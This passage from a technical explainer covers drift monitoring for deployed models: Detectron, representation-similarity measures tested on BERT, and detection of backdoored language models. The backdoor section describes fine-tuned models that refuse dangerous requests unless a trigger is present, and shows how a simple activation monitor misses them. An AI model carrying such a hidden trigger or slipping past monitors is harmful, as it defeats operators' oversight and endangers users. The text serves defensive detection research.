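Without labels, we can check whether the training data determine the model's answers to the new inputs. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) does this with a method called Detectron, which trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed one on the training data but disagree with it as much as possible on the new inputs. If disagreement is easier to achieve on the new inputs than on a batch of normal ones, the new inputs are probably outside the range where we can trust the model. Madras and colleagues used a similar idea for single inputs.

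Detectron weights each disagreement on the $m$ new inputs by $1/(m+1)$ so that the classifiers don't give up accuracy on the training data just to disagree. With this weight, disagreeing on all $m$ inputs counts for less than one extra agreement on the training data. Detectron trains up to five classifiers in turn, each on the new inputs that the earlier ones did not disagree on. It sets the threshold by repeating the procedure on 100 batches of normal inputs.

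Ginsberg and colleagues tested it on new photographs collected in a similar way to CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-10.1), tissue slides from other hospitals (Camelyon17), and records of heart patients from other health systems. In all three cases, the model's accuracy dropped significantly on the new data. These are the shares of batches in which each method detected the shift, with a false alarm rate of 5%:

| Data | New inputs | Relative Mahalanobis distance | Output probabilities | Detectron |
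|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Tissue slides | 10 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| Tissue slides | 50 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Heart disease | 10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Heart disease | 50 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-10.1, the activation-distance test raised an alarm no more often than it would on normal inputs, so it missed a harmful shift that Detectron usually caught with 50 images. The heart disease results are harder to compare because Detectron used decision trees there, while the other two methods used a neural network.

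Every shift in the table was harmful, so these experiments do not show that Detectron ignores harmless shifts. A fair test would include harmless shifts, such as the rotated objects in COIL-100, and count how often Detectron raises an alarm on them.

Detectron also assumes that the right answer to a given input stays the same. If a tax rate changes, last year's correct answer becomes wrong, but the questions, activations and outputs can all stay as they were. No monitor can detect this without new labels or some other information about the change.

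Ginsberg and colleagues found that a few training steps were often enough on small image models. Training a large language model this way, once for the new batch and 100 times for the normal batches, would take far more computation than any activation test.

### When the model itself changes

Comparing activations is harder when the model changes. After a network is retrained from a new random starting point, the fifth coordinate of its activations may be unrelated to the fifth coordinate of the old ones. Researchers therefore use measures that compare the overall arrangement of the activations.

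Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, checked whether such measures respond to changes in what a network can do and ignore other changes. They compared three:

- The orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining difference.
- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares which inputs each network represents as similar. The directions along which activations vary most dominate the result.
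- Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) finds matching directions in the two networks and averages their correlations. Rescaling a direction does not change its correlation.

CKA and PWCCA make opposite choices, much like the Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances, and each failed a simple test. Ding and colleagues compared copies of BERT, a 2018 language model, that differed only in their random starting point. According to PWCCA, the seventh layers of two copies were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of the same copy.

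They then deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. CKA measured a larger difference from the original layer than between two copies of the model only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, a probe's accuracy at classifying sentence sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The Procrustes distance exceeded its own value for two copies at about 85% deletion, and PWCCA did so at about 55%.

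In their main experiments, Ding and colleagues measured how well each distance from the best-performing network predicted the loss of some ability. These are the rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

| What differs between the networks | Ability | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer | Matching questions with answers (probe) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
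| Random start and deleted components | Judging sentiment (probe) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random start of fine-tuning | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Random starts of pretraining and fine-tuning | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Random starts of pretraining and fine-tuning | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The measures worked well for large changes, such as using a different layer or deleting most of the components. In the last row, they barely predicted which model would do badly. *ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark, also correlates similarity scores with differences in accuracy.

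The results show that a general measure of how much a model has changed can be a poor guide to what it can still do. They do not show whether weights based on the output would help, because none of these measures uses them.

### One large difference, several possible causes

A fine-tuned model usually keeps the original model's coordinates, so we can run both on the same prompt and subtract one activation from the other. Zhong and Raghunathan (*Watch the Weights*, 2025) tested the length of this difference as a simple way to detect backdoors. They used five published language models trained to refuse dangerous requests unless the prompt contained a trigger.

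They measured the difference at a middle layer, just before the model's reply, and set the threshold so that about 2% of ordinary user prompts would exceed it. An alarm on a dangerous request without the trigger was false, because the model handles such requests as its safety training intended. The last column gives the results for WeightWatch, their own method:

| Model | Length: flagged with trigger | Length: flagged without trigger | WeightWatch: flagged with trigger |
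|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 39.0% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 84.7% | 100% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 71.6% | 100% |
| 4 | 51.8% | 73.5% | 100% |
| 5 | 19.8% | 69.7% | 100% |

On three of the five models, the simple method flagged dangerous requests more often without the trigger than with it. Zhong and Raghunathan explain that fine-tuning had taught these models both to refuse dangerous requests and to obey the trigger. Learning each behavior changed the activations, and it is impossible to tell from a single length which behavior is responsible.

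On the fifth model, comparing outputs by the probabilities of the reply's first word did not solve the problem. The model usually began its refusals with "Sorry", but often began its replies to both harmless requests and triggered dangerous ones with "Sure". By this measure, the triggered requests looked more normal than the ones the model correctly refused. Weighting activations by their effect on the first word would probably have the same problem.

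WeightWatch subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, finds the main directions of the difference, and records the normal range of activations along each one separately. An activation outside the range for even one direction triggers an alarm. WeightWatch flagged under 2% of ordinary prompts, but it requires the original model's weights, which an operator may not have.

### Why keep an unweighted drift signal?

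One reason to keep monitoring activations, even if errors are what matter, is that labels can arrive late. A bank may not know for a year or more whether a customer will repay a loan, but it can already compare this week's activations with last year's.

A direction that is irrelevant to one task may matter to another. Suppose a company uses the activations in the two-dimensional example for a second task, in which the answer is "yes" when $a_2$ is above 1. If the average of $a_2$ rises by 0.5, the first task's answers don't change, but the share of "yes" answers in the second rises from 16% to 31%. A drift signal weighted for the first task would not detect this change.

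The operator may also not know which abilities to test, and Ding and colleagues point out that a small set of tests may miss some differences between two networks. In the third row of their table, 100 fine-tuned models did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The distances predicted accuracy on the misleading pairs moderately well, although Ding and colleagues computed them only from ordinary sentences. An unweighted comparison can therefore help detect a failure that the usual tests miss.

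### The cost of running both signals

Comparing averages takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the activations and the monitor only has to add them up. For a model with 4,096 coordinates, the trusted covariance takes about 67 megabytes to store. MMD requires more computation because it compares activations in pairs, and 10,000 old and 10,000 new activations form about 200 million pairs. Rabanser and colleagues stopped using it above 1,000 new images for this reason. Weighting by effect on the output adds a partial pass through the model for each input, but the operator can do this for only a random sample of inputs.

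Labeling usually takes the most work, and the number of labels the operator needs depends on how much harm has occurred. With an alarm threshold of 17.5%, an ordinary one-off test needs about 50 labels for an even chance of detecting an error rate of 30%, but about 980 for an error rate of 20%. At two minutes per label, the first takes under two hours and the second about 33. A test that allows for repeated checking needs more labels.

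An unweighted signal will react to harmless changes, so it makes sense to use it to decide when to label more inputs, and to base decisions about retraining or withdrawing the model on the error test. The operator should also label a small random sample when there is no drift alarm, because activation tests can miss harmful shifts, as the relative Mahalanobis distance did on CIFAR-10.1.
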